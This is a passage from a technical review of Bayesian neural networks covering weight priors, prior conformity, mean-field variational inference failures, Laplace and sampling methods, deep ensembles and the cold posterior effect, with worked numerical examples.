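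Some of the shared structure seems to come from the inputs rather than the labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the covariance of first-layer filters aligned with the covariance of image patches, whether the CIFAR-10 labels were real or random. Guth and colleagues also found that the main directions of a layer's input activations closely approximate those of its weights, especially in early layers. This suggests a simple way for layers to become dependent, since the activations that shape one layer's weights come from the layers before it.

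Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, based on more than 1,200 models, including 500 adapters (small trainable additions to a frozen network) for the language model Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers and 50 LLaMA models. For each architecture, a few directions captured most of the variation in the weights, even though the models learned different tasks.

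This is weaker evidence about a prior than the number of models suggests. All the Mistral adapters attach to the same frozen weights, so their layers share a frame of reference from the start. The researchers' mathematical analysis covers models fine-tuned from common weights, and they present it as motivation, not proof. Networks trained from scratch, such as the ResNet-50 that Kaushik and colleagues also tested, are more relevant. But the method analyses each layer separately, so the results concern dependence within layers, not between them.

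### Wide networks and prior conformity

Results for the posterior differ from those for trained weights. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, by Kobialka and colleagues, examines how the posterior changes when a network has more hidden units than the task needs. Its simplest case extends the two-weight network to M linear hidden units, f(x) = Σₘ w₁ₘw₂ₘx, where every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance τ². If the data fix the slope at β, the M products w₁ₘw₂ₘ add up to β. The units are interchangeable, so each product has posterior mean β/M. Each weight has posterior mean zero, so β/M is also the covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

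The table shows the effect for β = 2 and τ = 1.

| Hidden units M | Covariance within a unit | Variance of each weight | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.46 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

As M grows, the covariance approaches 0 and the variance approaches its prior value of 1. The remaining gap in the variance is of order 1/M, not 1/M² as the paper states. For β = 0, the variance is exactly τ²(1 − 1/M).

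The scaled form of the default prior gives the outgoing weights variance 1/M. The covariance is still β/M, but the correlation falls more slowly, as 1/√M. For 100 units, the correlation is 0.19 instead of 0.02.

Weights that are only weakly correlated in every pair can still be jointly dependent. With 100 units and unit variances, the slope, which is the sum of the products of the weights, has a standard deviation of 10 under the prior and 0 under the posterior. The data fix this sum while hardly changing the distribution of any one pair of weights.

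### The same shift in every layer

For ReLU networks of any depth without biases, Kobialka and colleagues proved a theorem about the norms of adjacent layers. Let layer l have d_l weights with prior variance τ_l². Under the prior, the squared norm of the layer divided by τ_l² has mean d_l. Under the posterior,

E‖W_l‖² / τ_l² = d_l + B

where B is the same for every layer. The data therefore shift every layer's scaled squared norm by the same amount.

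The proof combines two facts. Integration by parts shows that the mean of W_l · ∇L, where L is the negative log-likelihood, plus the mean scaled squared norm equals d_l. The rescaling argument of Du and colleagues shows that W_l · ∇L is the same for every layer, so its mean, with the sign reversed, is the common shift B. For regression with noise variance s², this works out as

B = E[Σᵢ f(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))] / s²

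In the two-weight network with y = 2, the mean square of each weight rises from 1 to 2.12. With y = 0, it falls to 0.56.

The shift is the same for every layer, so it has the largest relative effect on small layers. The layers of the example network have 1,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 100 weights. A shift of 50 raises the mean squared weight by 50% in the last layer, 5% in the first and 0.5% in the two middle layers. The last layer's squared norm cannot be negative, so B cannot be below −100, and no dataset can lower the mean squared weight of a middle layer by more than 1%.

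This balance is weaker than under gradient flow, which fixes the difference between layer norms throughout each training run. The theorem fixes only the difference between the posterior means of those norms, so individual posterior draws can be far out of balance. B must also average to zero over datasets simulated from the model. If B were positive on nearly every real task, that would be evidence against the prior's scale, but not by itself against independence.

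### Directions that the data leave alone

Kobialka and colleagues use the term prior conformity for the tendency of posterior weights to look like draws from the prior. Their explanation uses a Laplace approximation around well-fitting weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs at the training inputs with respect to the weights. The inverse of the posterior covariance is then approximately

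JᵀΥJ + I/τ²

where Υ weights the training examples, for instance by 1/s² each in regression. If a direction v in weight space satisfies Jv = 0, moving along it does not change the fit to first order. The first term then contributes nothing, and the posterior variance in that direction is τ², the same as under the prior.

With 500 training examples, J has 500 rows for the example network's 21,100 weights, so the data leave at least 20,600 directions in weight space unconstrained. Averaged over the weights, the posterior variance is then at least 97.6% of the prior variance. This argument applies only locally, where the outputs are nearly linear in the weights.

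Redundancy therefore produces weights that resemble the prior, so this resemblance does not show that the prior suits the task. Redundancy also makes the average-posterior test less informative, because most directions in weight space would match the prior on every task.

### The sampling experiments

To check these predictions, Kobialka and colleagues drew far more posterior samples than earlier studies. For a network with four hidden layers of 16 units, they collected 10 million samples from 10,000 chains on *airfoil*, a small regression dataset, and 8 million on *ionosphere*, a classification dataset. They also drew 1 million samples for a larger regression dataset and 1 million for a small convolutional network on images of clothing.

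Pairs of weights from the middle layers had smooth distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while those from the first and last layers had distributions that were very concentrated or had several peaks. The researchers attribute this difference to biases, which break the rescaling symmetry where data enter and leave the network. In the fully connected networks, the equal shift suggests that the last layer also differs because it has far fewer weights than the 256 in each middle layer. The first layer is also small on *airfoil*, where five inputs give it 80 weights, but not on *ionosphere*, where 34 inputs give it 544. In a network too small for its task, the samples instead formed the distinct patterns that symmetries produce.

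Substantial correlations remained even in the larger networks. On *airfoil*, the covariance matrices of the sampled weights had an intricate structure at both network sizes tested, and the researchers saw no sign that the larger network ignored the data. They conclude that each weight's distribution looks like the prior because it averages over many unconstrained directions, not because the weights have become independent.

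Even 10 million samples leave some uncertainty about the exact posterior. The sampler starts its chains from networks fitted by ordinary training, and a single chain rarely moves between different arrangements of the units, so the share of samples in each region partly reflects where training ended. The theory also applies mainly to fully connected ReLU networks, and its more detailed results for one hidden layer assume a fixed assignment of redundant units to the units they duplicate. Experiments suggest that similar effects occur in convolutional and residual networks, but the theorem on layer norms does not cover those networks.

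## What follows for approximate inference

Many practitioners assume independent Gaussian weights twice, once in the prior and again in mean-field variational inference, where the approximate posterior is also a product of Gaussians. The second assumption causes errors of its own, which a better prior does not correct.

The earlier network without hidden layers, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the difference between assuming independent weights in the prior and assuming them in the approximate posterior. After its one measurement at x = (1, 1), the exact posterior gives each weight a variance of 0.56 and the pair a correlation of −0.8, even though the weights are independent in the prior. The mean-field approximation sets the correlation to zero and gives each weight a variance of 0.2, the variance it would have if the other weight were known. A Gaussian with correlated weights would match the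 posterior exactly, so the whole error comes from the mean-field approximation. With a prior that correlates the weights, mean-field inference would still give an approximate posterior in which they are independent.

### The variational penalty

Variational inference fits an approximate posterior q by maximising the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from q to the prior, which penalises q for moving away from the prior. This objective is a lower bound on log p(D), and the gap is the KL divergence from q to the posterior.

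For one weight with q = N(m, s²) and a standard normal prior, the penalty is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) under q. The average of log q(w) is −½ log(2πs²) − ½, and the average of log p(w) is −½ log(2π) − ½(m² + s²). Subtracting gives the formula quoted in the first section, here with a prior variance of 1:

½ (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

The penalty is zero only when m = 0 and s = 1, which is the prior. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 0.5 nats. With a mean of zero, it is 1.81 nats for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 4.11 nats for 0.01. If a weight has no effect on the fit, nothing offsets its penalty, so the best q sets that weight's distribution to the prior.

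This lets the approximation switch off spare hidden units with only a small increase in KL divergence from the prior. For example, a tanh unit with 13 inputs, a bias and one outgoing weight has 15 parameters. Holding all of them at a standard deviation of 0.1 adds at least 27 nats to the KL divergence. Fixing only the outgoing weight near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, adds 4.1 nats. The unit then has almost no influence on the output, so its 14 incoming parameters can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the divergence.

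Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a network with 50 tanh units to the Boston Housing data, which has 13 inputs. For 39 of the units, the approximate posterior was concentrated near zero for the outgoing weights and matched the prior for the incoming weights. To rule out a failure of the optimiser, they simulated data from networks whose weights came from the prior and started the approximation at the true weights. The approximation still switched off many units, though fewer with 100 data points than with five.

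The exact posterior keeps the outgoing weights of spare units spread out, and dependence between the weights makes the units' contributions cancel. An approximation with independent weights cannot produce this cancellation, so every active unit adds noise to the output, and the easiest way to reduce the noise is to switch units off. Trippe and Turner object that with few data the modeller should be very uncertain about most outgoing weights, rather than confident that they are zero.

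They also tested a more restricted approximation in which all the weights share one fixed variance, so it cannot switch units off. Its average test log-likelihood was better than the mean-field version's on four of six small regression datasets. Most of the differences were within the standard errors, and only one was large (−0.70 against −1.00 on a yacht dataset). The evidence that units switch off is therefore stronger than the evidence that this harms predictions.

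### The price of covering one peak

Permuting hidden units produces equivalent copies of each posterior peak, and a single Gaussian q can match at most one of them. Suppose the posterior consists of K well-separated copies, each with probability 1/K, and q matches one copy perfectly. The density of q there is K times the posterior density, so the KL divergence is log K. For a layer of 100 units, K is 100! and the divergence is 364 nats. For the example network, which has three such layers, the divergence is 1,091 nats.

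Predictions are unaffected, because every copy computes the same function. The bound, however, becomes a poor guide for comparing networks. A layer of 200 units lowers it by 863 nats, 499 more than a layer of 100 units, so a modeller who used the bound to choose a width would penalise the wider network for a difference that has no effect on predictions.

Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) prove in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* that averaging q over all permutations of the hidden units raises the bound by exactly the mutual information between the permutation and the weights. This measures how well one can tell from the weights which permutation produced them. If the permuted copies of q do not overlap, the gain is log K, where K is the number of permutations. It is zero if q is already unchanged by permutations.

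Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, call the difference between the two bounds the invariance gap. The gap varies with q and vanishes when q equals the prior, so maximising the ordinary bound pulls q towards the prior for reasons unrelated to the data. The pull from permutations alone is weak. If every weight of the example network had a standard deviation of 0.1, the total penalty would be at least 38,000 nats, and the 1,091 nats from permutations would be about 3% of it.

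A second problem arises when the copies are close together. Gelberg and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two others with standard deviation 1. When the centres were less than about five standard deviations apart, the best fit was centred halfway between them. At larger distances it was centred on one of them. Ober shows that, in a small model with a two-peaked posterior, the approximate predictions were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones when the peaks were close together or far apart. They were clearly wrong at an intermediate distance, where the Gaussian put substantial probability in the valley between the peaks.

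It is less clear whether real networks have copies within five posterior standard deviations of each other. For networks with one hidden layer, Gelberg and colleagues prove that the distance to the nearest copy, relative to the length of the weight vector, shrinks as the layer widens. But the length of the vector grows with width, so the theorem does not show that copies come this close. In a network with ten inputs and one output, swapping two units drawn from the standard normal prior gives a copy about 6.6 away. That is 66 standard deviations if the data have narrowed each weight's standard deviation to 0.1, but only 6.6 if the data have not narrowed the prior.

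Gelberg and colleagues trained the averaged approximation by estimating the extra term from a few random permutations at each step. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30 hidden units and made no difference with 10. The estimate becomes noisier in larger networks, which currently limits the method.

### Wide mean-field networks ignore the data

In a network with M linear hidden units and the scaled prior, the slope is (1/√M) Σ vⱼwⱼ, where all the v and w are standard normal under the prior. In the exact posterior, every weight has mean zero, and the slope comes from a slight correlation between the two weights of each unit. A mean-field approximation has no correlations, so the slope has to come from the means. For an average slope of β, the products of the means must add up to β√M. A unit whose weights have means a and b adds at least (a² + b²)/2 nats to the KL penalty,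 and this is at least |ab|. The total penalty is therefore at least β√M nats, however the units share the slope.

Suppose we measure y = 2 at x = 1, with noise variance 0.25. Moving from the prior to a perfect fit improves the expected log-likelihood by (1 + 4)/(2 × 0.25) = 10 nats, so no optimal approximation has a penalty above 10. The mean slope therefore cannot exceed 10/√M, which is 1 at a width of 100 and 0.1 at a width of 10,000. In the wide limit, the exact posterior has a mean of 1.6 and is only 1.7 nats from the prior.

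*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for networks of any depth with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function such as tanh. As the width grows, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, whatever the data. The proof has the same two steps. First, the penalty has an upper bound that depends on the data but not on the width. Second, under that bound, the predictions can differ from the prior's by at most an amount proportional to 1/√M.

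The theorem's guarantee requires the width M to be large compared with N^(L+1) for N data points and L hidden layers. For 500 points and one hidden layer, that means well over 250,000 units. In experiments, the effect appears at much smaller widths. On a dataset of two points, networks with more than about 1,000 units gave mean predictions within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean, even though the targets were −1 and +1.

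Wide ReLU networks can avoid reverting to the prior because the average output of a ReLU unit is positive and depends on the input. Giving each of the M outgoing weights a mean of 1/√M adds only half a nat in total to the KL divergence from the prior, at any width, and the mean prediction then follows the average activation. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do not revert to the prior. But such a small shift in the means can produce only functions of one particular shape, and on the ordinary datasets they tried, the fit got worse with width for both ReLU and tanh networks.

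Kurle and colleagues attribute the collapse of the mean-field approximation to directions in which the weights can move without changing the fit. Their model predicts the average of K weights, each with prior variance K, so only the sum of the weights matters. With ten observations of y = 1 and a noise variance of 0.059, one mean-field approximation gives exactly the right predictions, but the objective penalises it by an invariance gap of about 2.1 nats for each weight after the first. At 100 weights, the gap is about 205 nats, while fitting the data can improve the objective by at most 171. As K grows, the best mean-field approximation therefore moves towards the prior and no longer predicts correctly. If the objective corrected for the gap, the same mean-field family would predict correctly.

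### Too much uncertainty in some places and too little in others

Mean-field inference understates uncertainty about the weights, as textbooks usually warn, but it can overstate uncertainty about a prediction. In the opening example, the exact posterior variance of the prediction at (1, 1), where the measurement was made, is 0.22, while the mean-field variance is 0.4. At (1, −1), where the measurement gives no information, the exact variance is 2 and the mean-field variance is again 0.4.

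Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression with a common prior variance. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is never below the exact one. The ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the posterior's principal directions also average exactly 1, so if many directions have too little variance, the few informed by the data must have far too much.

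The table shows how this changes as weights are added. Each input has length 1 and equal coordinates, the prior is standard normal, and there is one measurement with noise variance 0.25.

| Number of weights | Exact variance along the data | Mean-field variance in every direction | Exact variance in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1 |
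| 1,024 | 0.20 | 0.996 | 1 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field approximation is almost the same as the prior, even though the measurement reduced the exact variance by 80%. The information about one direction is spread over all the weights, so the variance of each one barely changes. Odgers and colleagues proved that the mean-field variance converges to the prior variance as weights are added, provided the length of the inputs stays fixed. Multiplying every variance by 0.2 would correct the predictions along the data, which is one reason artificially sharpened posteriors can help mean-field networks.

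The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues trained two BNNs on a sine curve, each with two hidden layers. The one with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars around the data than the one with 16.

Foong and colleagues studied the opposite error. They considered a ReLU network with one hidden layer and an approximate posterior in which the weights are independent Gaussians. They proved a bound for any two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point between the inputs that is closer to the origin than both, the predictive variance cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If the network is confident about two clusters of data placed this way, it must also be confident in the gap between them. The proof covers every choice of means and variances, so neither a different prior nor a better optimiser can remove the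 bound. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same model did show more uncertainty in the gap, which points to the approximation as the cause.

### The case that depth makes independence harmless

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks do not need complicated approximate posteriors, because layers of independent weights can combine to produce correlated effects. In the two-input example, we can add a hidden layer with two linear units that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and have outgoing weights c and v. The effective weights on the inputs are then c + v and c − v. If c and v are independent Gaussians with variances 0.056 and 0.5, the effective weights each have variance 0.56 and their correlation is −0.8, as in the original posterior.

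A linear network with three or more layers of independent weights can provably produce correlations between any pair of effective weights. For nonlinear networks with two hidden layers, a mean-field distribution over the weights can provably match the true predictive distribution at any input as closely as desired. Roughly, the first hidden layer supplies a random number, and the rest of the network transforms it into a draw from the required distribution.

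Variational inference may not find such a distribution even though one exists. In the example, the four weights from the inputs must stay close to ±1, and holding them there with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowers the variational bound by 18.4 nats. The mean-field approximation of the original two-weight network falls short of log p(D) by only 0.51 nats, so capturing the correlation this way would lower the bound overall. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may need very wide layers and very small weight variances, both of which can make the bound very low. They add that it may be hard to choose a weight prior that gives the desired prior over functions, and that the best approximation in weight space may not be the best in function space.

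The argument therefore rests mostly on their experiments. They drew Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples for networks with about 1,000 weights and between one and ten hidden layers, then fitted both a correlated and an independent Gaussian to the samples around one peak. The extra error from assuming independence was large in shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth, although the samples were less reliable at some depths. On the small Iris dataset, correlated approximations did better than independent ones with one hidden layer, but not with two or more.

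Their comparison on ImageNet uses SWAG, one of the methods that Laurent and colleagues tested. For a 152-layer network, the independent version had an accuracy of 80.0% and the correlated version 79.1%. But the calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.057 for the independent version and 0.028 for the correlated one. With a second architecture, the two versions were equally accurate, and their calibration errors again differed by a factor of about two. Assuming independence therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but it did worsen the uncertainty estimates, which are the usual reason for using a BNN.

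Foong and colleagues had proved a similar result for the mean and variance of predictions, but they then found that variational inference in deeper networks could still be overconfident between clusters of data. Coker and colleagues argue that a good mean-field distribution may exist in a wide, deep network, but the one that maximizes the variational bound ignores the data. Kurle and colleagues reconcile the results in the same way, arguing that the mean-field family is expressive enough but the objective does not select its good members. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets and found that the two mean-field methods were consistently the weakest, even at their best temperatures. The critics therefore have the stronger case about which distributions variational inference finds, although their theorems cover limits that practical networks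 may not reach.

### Conditioning each layer on the earlier ones

A variational approximation can instead include dependence between layers. *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks* starts from the fact that, given the earlier weights, a network with Gaussian noise is a linear regression from the last hidden layer to the targets, so the exact posterior of the last layer is a Gaussian with a known formula.

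In the two-weight network with y = 2 and noise variance 0.25, the formula gives w₂ a precision (inverse variance) of 1 + 4w₁² and a mean of

8w₁ / (1 + 4w₁²)

When w₁ is 1.32 or −1.32, the mean of w₂ equals w₁. With this rule, a single broad Gaussian for w₁ covers both peaks of the posterior, even though w₂ is also Gaussian given w₁. A mean-field approximation that placed probability at both values of w₁ would also place probability on pairs with opposite signs, which fit badly.

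Hidden layers have no targets, so Ober and Aitchison learn artificial ones. They choose a small set of artificial inputs, called inducing points, and learn a target and a noise level for every unit at each inducing point. To draw a network, the method samples the first layer's weights from the regression onto its artificial targets, passes the inducing points through those weights, and uses the resulting activations as inputs to the next layer's regression. Each layer's distribution therefore depends on the weights drawn for the layers before it.

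With this approximation, they reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adding altered images to the dataset or changing the temperature, which they report as the best result for a variational method under those conditions. A sampling method had reached 88% without changing the temperature, but it used altered images. The approximation needs more computation because every draw requires a matrix inversion in each layer. It is also still penalized for unmatched permutations, since each artificial target belongs to a particular unit and so fixes one ordering.

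### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation uses a single Gaussian centred on the MAP weights. Its inverse covariance is usually the matrix from the discussion of prior conformity,

H = JᵀΥJ + I/τ²

where J again contains the derivatives of the outputs at the training inputs. As explained there, the variance in directions that the data leave alone is simply the prior variance τ². With 500 training examples, this covers almost all of the example network's directions, and a modeller who halves the prior variance halves the Gaussian's variance in every one of them.

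At the peak (1.32, 1.32) of the two-weight network, H is 15 in the direction where both weights grow together. It is 1 in the rescaling direction, where one weight grows as the other shrinks and only the prior limits them. The ridge of equally good networks is curved, but the Gaussian extends along a straight line, so networks drawn from it have an average slope of 1.28, compared with 1.75 at the peak and about 1.7 under the exact posterior.

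For this reason, practitioners often replace the network with its linear approximation around the MAP weights, which is called linearised Laplace. The mean prediction at a new input is then the MAP prediction, and its variance is JH⁻¹Jᵀ, with J now evaluated at the new input. In the example, the mean slope returns to 1.75 and its standard deviation falls from 0.86 to 0.48. Away from the training data, J has components in directions that the data do not constrain, so the error bars there depend mainly on the prior variance.

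Large networks require a further simplification because H has one row and one column for each weight. Cheng and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which makes the weights independent again. In the example, this raises the variance of the slope from 0.23 to 0.44, and the same mechanism inflates the variance of mean-field predictions near the data. Their diagonal version did well on log-likelihood but had considerably worse calibration error than the other methods.

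The Gaussian also describes only one peak. The three-layer example has two separate groups of solutions, which predict 1.79 and 0 at the input (1, 0), and the Laplace approximation would centre on whichever group training found. Increasing the prior variance widens the Gaussian but does not make it describe the other group well.

### Sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, but it has difficulty moving between peaks. In the two-weight example, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a moving particle and starts each move with a random momentum. A chain at one peak reaches the other only if this momentum carries it over the saddle, where the density is 457 times lower than at the peak. That happens at most about once in 457 moves. With ten measurements averaging 2, it would happen about once in 10³⁴ moves.

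A chain stuck at one peak does no harm when the other peaks are permuted or sign-flipped copies of it, but it makes the usual checks misleading. A common diagnostic, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within each, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. Suppose the data fix the slope at 2, and half the chains are stuck where both weights are positive and half where both are negative. Each chain's average for w₁ is about 1.49 or −1.49 and its variance is about 0.24, so R̂ for w₁ is about 3.2, a clear failure, but R̂ for the slope, which determines every prediction, is 1.

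Convergence checks should therefore use the network's outputs rather than its weights, and should include inputs away from the training data. In the three-layer example, chains stuck in the two groups agree closely at (1, 1), where the measurement was made, but disagree completely at (1, 0), so a check at the training inputs alone would miss the problem. Even when chains agree, they may all have missed some important functions.

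Chains stay near their starting points, so recent methods start them at good points. *Connecting the Dots* starts each of 12 chains from a different member of a deep ensemble. After only 100 preparatory steps, each chain collects up to 8,000 samples. The table compares 1,000 samples with the ensemble alone, for networks with nine hidden layers of eight units. The score is the average log predictive density, so higher is better.

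| Dataset | Sampling from ensemble members | Ensemble alone |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| Bike sharing | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Concrete | 0.17 | −0.28 |
| Energy | 2.11 | 0.80 |

The samples improved the score on every dataset, so uncertainty around each peak matters as well as disagreement between peaks. However, these networks are very small, and their narrow layers leave little redundancy.

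*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) uses the same strategy with a different sampler, which moves through weight space at constant speed while the gradient and random noise change only its direction. Without modification, this sampler explored poorly and often failed in high dimensions. Starting from optimised networks reduced the error due to bad starting points and stopped chains from getting stuck there. The optimisation also produces a deep ensemble. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts the method to gradients from small batches of data, because using the full dataset at every step takes too much computation for large problems.

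Sampling still takes a lot of memory and computation at prediction time. Twelve chains of 1,000 samples produce 12,000 networks. With the example network's 21,100 weights, that means storing about 250 million numbers and running 12,000 networks for each new input. An ensemble of 12 networks needs about 250,000 numbers and 12 runs.

Starting from trained networks also makes the share of samples in each region depend partly on where training ended, as already noted for the experiments of Kobialka and colleagues. If two groups of functions have posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but training reaches each equally often, chains that never cross between the groups will give them equal weight. Running more chains only estimates those wrong proportions more precisely.

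### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble keeps one point per training run and ignores the region around it. If training uses weight decay and converges, each member is a local peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. In the two-weight network, every member that reaches a peak has a slope of 1.75, whatever the signs of its weights. The ensemble therefore shows no uncertainty, even though the measurement leaves the slope uncertain by about 0.5. In the three-layer example, however, some members predict 1.79 at (1, 0) and others predict 0, a disagreement that a single Gaussian misses.

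The members of an ensemble of large networks usually compute different functions, as Laurent and colleagues found for ResNet-18, and this is why ensembles do well in practice. Cheng and colleagues tested related methods that train several networks together with a repulsive force to keep them apart. Networks with different weights can compute the same function, so some versions apply the repulsion to the outputs instead of the weights. The repulsive methods often matched or exceeded ordinary training and were more stable across temperatures than the Gaussian approximations.

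## Whether the default prior harms predictions

All of these methods approximate the posterior, so making them more accurate helps only if the posterior itself predicts well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it predicted worse than a single ordinarily trained network, and that sharpening it improved the predictions. They named this improvement the cold posterior effect, and the default prior became one of the main suspected causes.

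### Temperature

The sharpening uses a temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the tempered posterior is the Bayesian posterior. A temperature below 1 multiplies every difference in log density by 1/T, which concentrates the probability around the peaks. As T approaches zero, all of the probability moves to the MAP weights. The cold posterior effect occurs when a temperature below 1 gives the best predictions on held-out data.

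In the two-weight network with y = 2, cooling to T = 0.1 leaves the peaks at (1.32, 1.32) and (−1.32, −1.32), but raises the density at each peak from 457 to about 4 × 10²⁶ times the density at (0, 0). Counting the measurement ten times and reducing the prior variance of each weight from 1 to 0.1 would give the same distribution at T = 1.

Variational methods usually temper only the likelihood, by giving the KL penalty a weight below 1. With a Gaussian prior, this differs from tempering the whole posterior only in the prior variance, so searching over both temperature and variance covers the same posteriors either way.

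### Why the best temperature should be 1

Suppose the true weights come from the prior and the labels from the likelihood. Given the data, a new label then follows p(y′ | x′, D), which is the predictive distribution at T = 1. No forecast has a higher expected log score than this distribution, so no other temperature can predict better than T = 1 on average over such datasets. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this with 100 simulated examples and small ReLU networks, for which T = 1 gave the best predictions.

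If a lower temperature consistently improves predictions on real data, the prior, the likelihood or the inference must be wrong. The network without hidden layers, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how the prior could be the cause. Suppose the weights in some field have variance 0.1, but the modeller assumes 1. After the measurement at (1, 1), the posterior variance of the prediction at (1, −1) is 2, whereas the right prior would give 0.2. Cooling to T = 0.1 also gives 0.2. At (1, 1), however, cooling reduces the variance from 0.22 to 0.022, but the right prior would give 0.11. The cooled network is therefore overconfident near the data.

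Cooling can also improve predictions if the modeller overestimates the noise in the labels or if the approximate posterior is too spread out, so an improvement from cooling is not enough to identify its cause.

### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues studied two classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text model on IMDB film reviews. They gave every weight a standard normal prior and sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo, using gradients from small batches of data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved clearly at temperatures below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged prediction beat a single trained network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier papers had used similar temperatures without drawing attention to them, and Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a deep BNN performed well at T = 1.

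They found little evidence that inaccurate inference caused the effect. The sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the simulated data and passed tests that compare its statistics with known theoretical values. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect.

The evidence pointed more towards the prior. The effect appeared at every prior variance Wenzel and colleagues tried, and it grew as they made fully connected networks deeper or wider. In an experiment with smaller training sets, where the prior has more influence, the two classifiers gave different results. The team concluded that the prior was implicated but might not be the only cause.

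### Functions drawn from the prior

They also examined the functions the prior produces. For ResNet-20, they drew weights from the standard normal prior and computed the class probabilities for all the CIFAR-10 training images. Each drawn network gave most of its probability to the same few classes for every image. Different draws favoured different classes, so the average over 100 draws was close to uniform. The scaled form of the prior produced equally concentrated predictions, even with biases close to zero.

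The kernel formula for wide ReLU networks suggests why rescaling does not help. Without biases, the scale of the weights does not affect which class scores highest, but depth does because it makes the outputs for different inputs more alike. For two perpendicular inputs, the correlation between outputs is 0.60 with three hidden layers and 0.87 with ten. A random two-class network gives both inputs the same class in 71% of draws with three hidden layers and 84% with ten, compared with 50% if the outputs were unrelated. These percentages do not apply directly to ResNet-20, which has shortcut connections and normalisation layers.

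Concentrated draws imply an odd prior belief about image classifiers, but they do not show that predictions suffer. A network that gives every image the same class is right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the 50,000 labelled training images rule it out. Predictions depend on how the prior divides its probability among the networks that fit the data, and we can learn little about that from typical prior draws.

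### Priors modelled on trained weights

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin and colleagues looked for better priors by measuring the weights of trained networks. They trained without weight decay so that a Gaussian penalty would not shape the weights. In a fully connected network with 100 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the weights were heavy-tailed in the early layers and nearly Gaussian in the later ones.

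Convolutional networks showed a different pattern in their filters, which are small grids of weights, here 3 × 3, that slide across the image. Weights at neighbouring positions in a filter were strongly correlated, and in the ResNet this correlation grew stronger in later layers. The researchers found no correlations between channels, but their method could not have detected most of them, because permuting the channels leaves the function unchanged.

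Each trained network reflects one dataset and one training algorithm, so by the average-posterior test these patterns are weak evidence about the prior. Fortuin and colleagues used them to choose candidate priors, then judged the candidates by their predictions.

Two candidates, the Laplace and Student-t distributions, have heavy tails. Moving a weight from 0 to 5 lowers the log density by 12.5 under a standard normal prior but by only 7.1 under a Laplace prior with the same variance, so a few very large weights are much less costly. The third candidate is a Gaussian in which two weights of the same filter, at a distance d apart, have covariance

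σ² exp(−d/λ),  with σ = λ = 1

The correlation is then 0.37 between neighbouring weights and 0.06 between weights at opposite corners of the filter. The prior favours smooth filters. The filter's response to a uniform patch of ones has variance 25.3, and its response to a checkerboard of ones and minus ones has variance 4.2. Both variances would be 9 if the weights were independent. Weights in different filters, and therefore in different layers, remain independent.

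For each combination of prior, temperature, network and dataset, they ran five chains of 2,700 passes through the training data and kept 250 samples from each. The sampler was a refined version of the one Wenzel and colleagues had used. The results differed by type of network:

| Network and data | Heavy-tailed priors | Spatially correlated Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Better than the Gaussian; effect gone or reversed | Not tested |
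| Convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Similar at T = 1 and worse when cooled; no effect | Slightly better; effect remains |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Worse; effect reduced | Better, mainly at low temperatures; effect slightly stronger |

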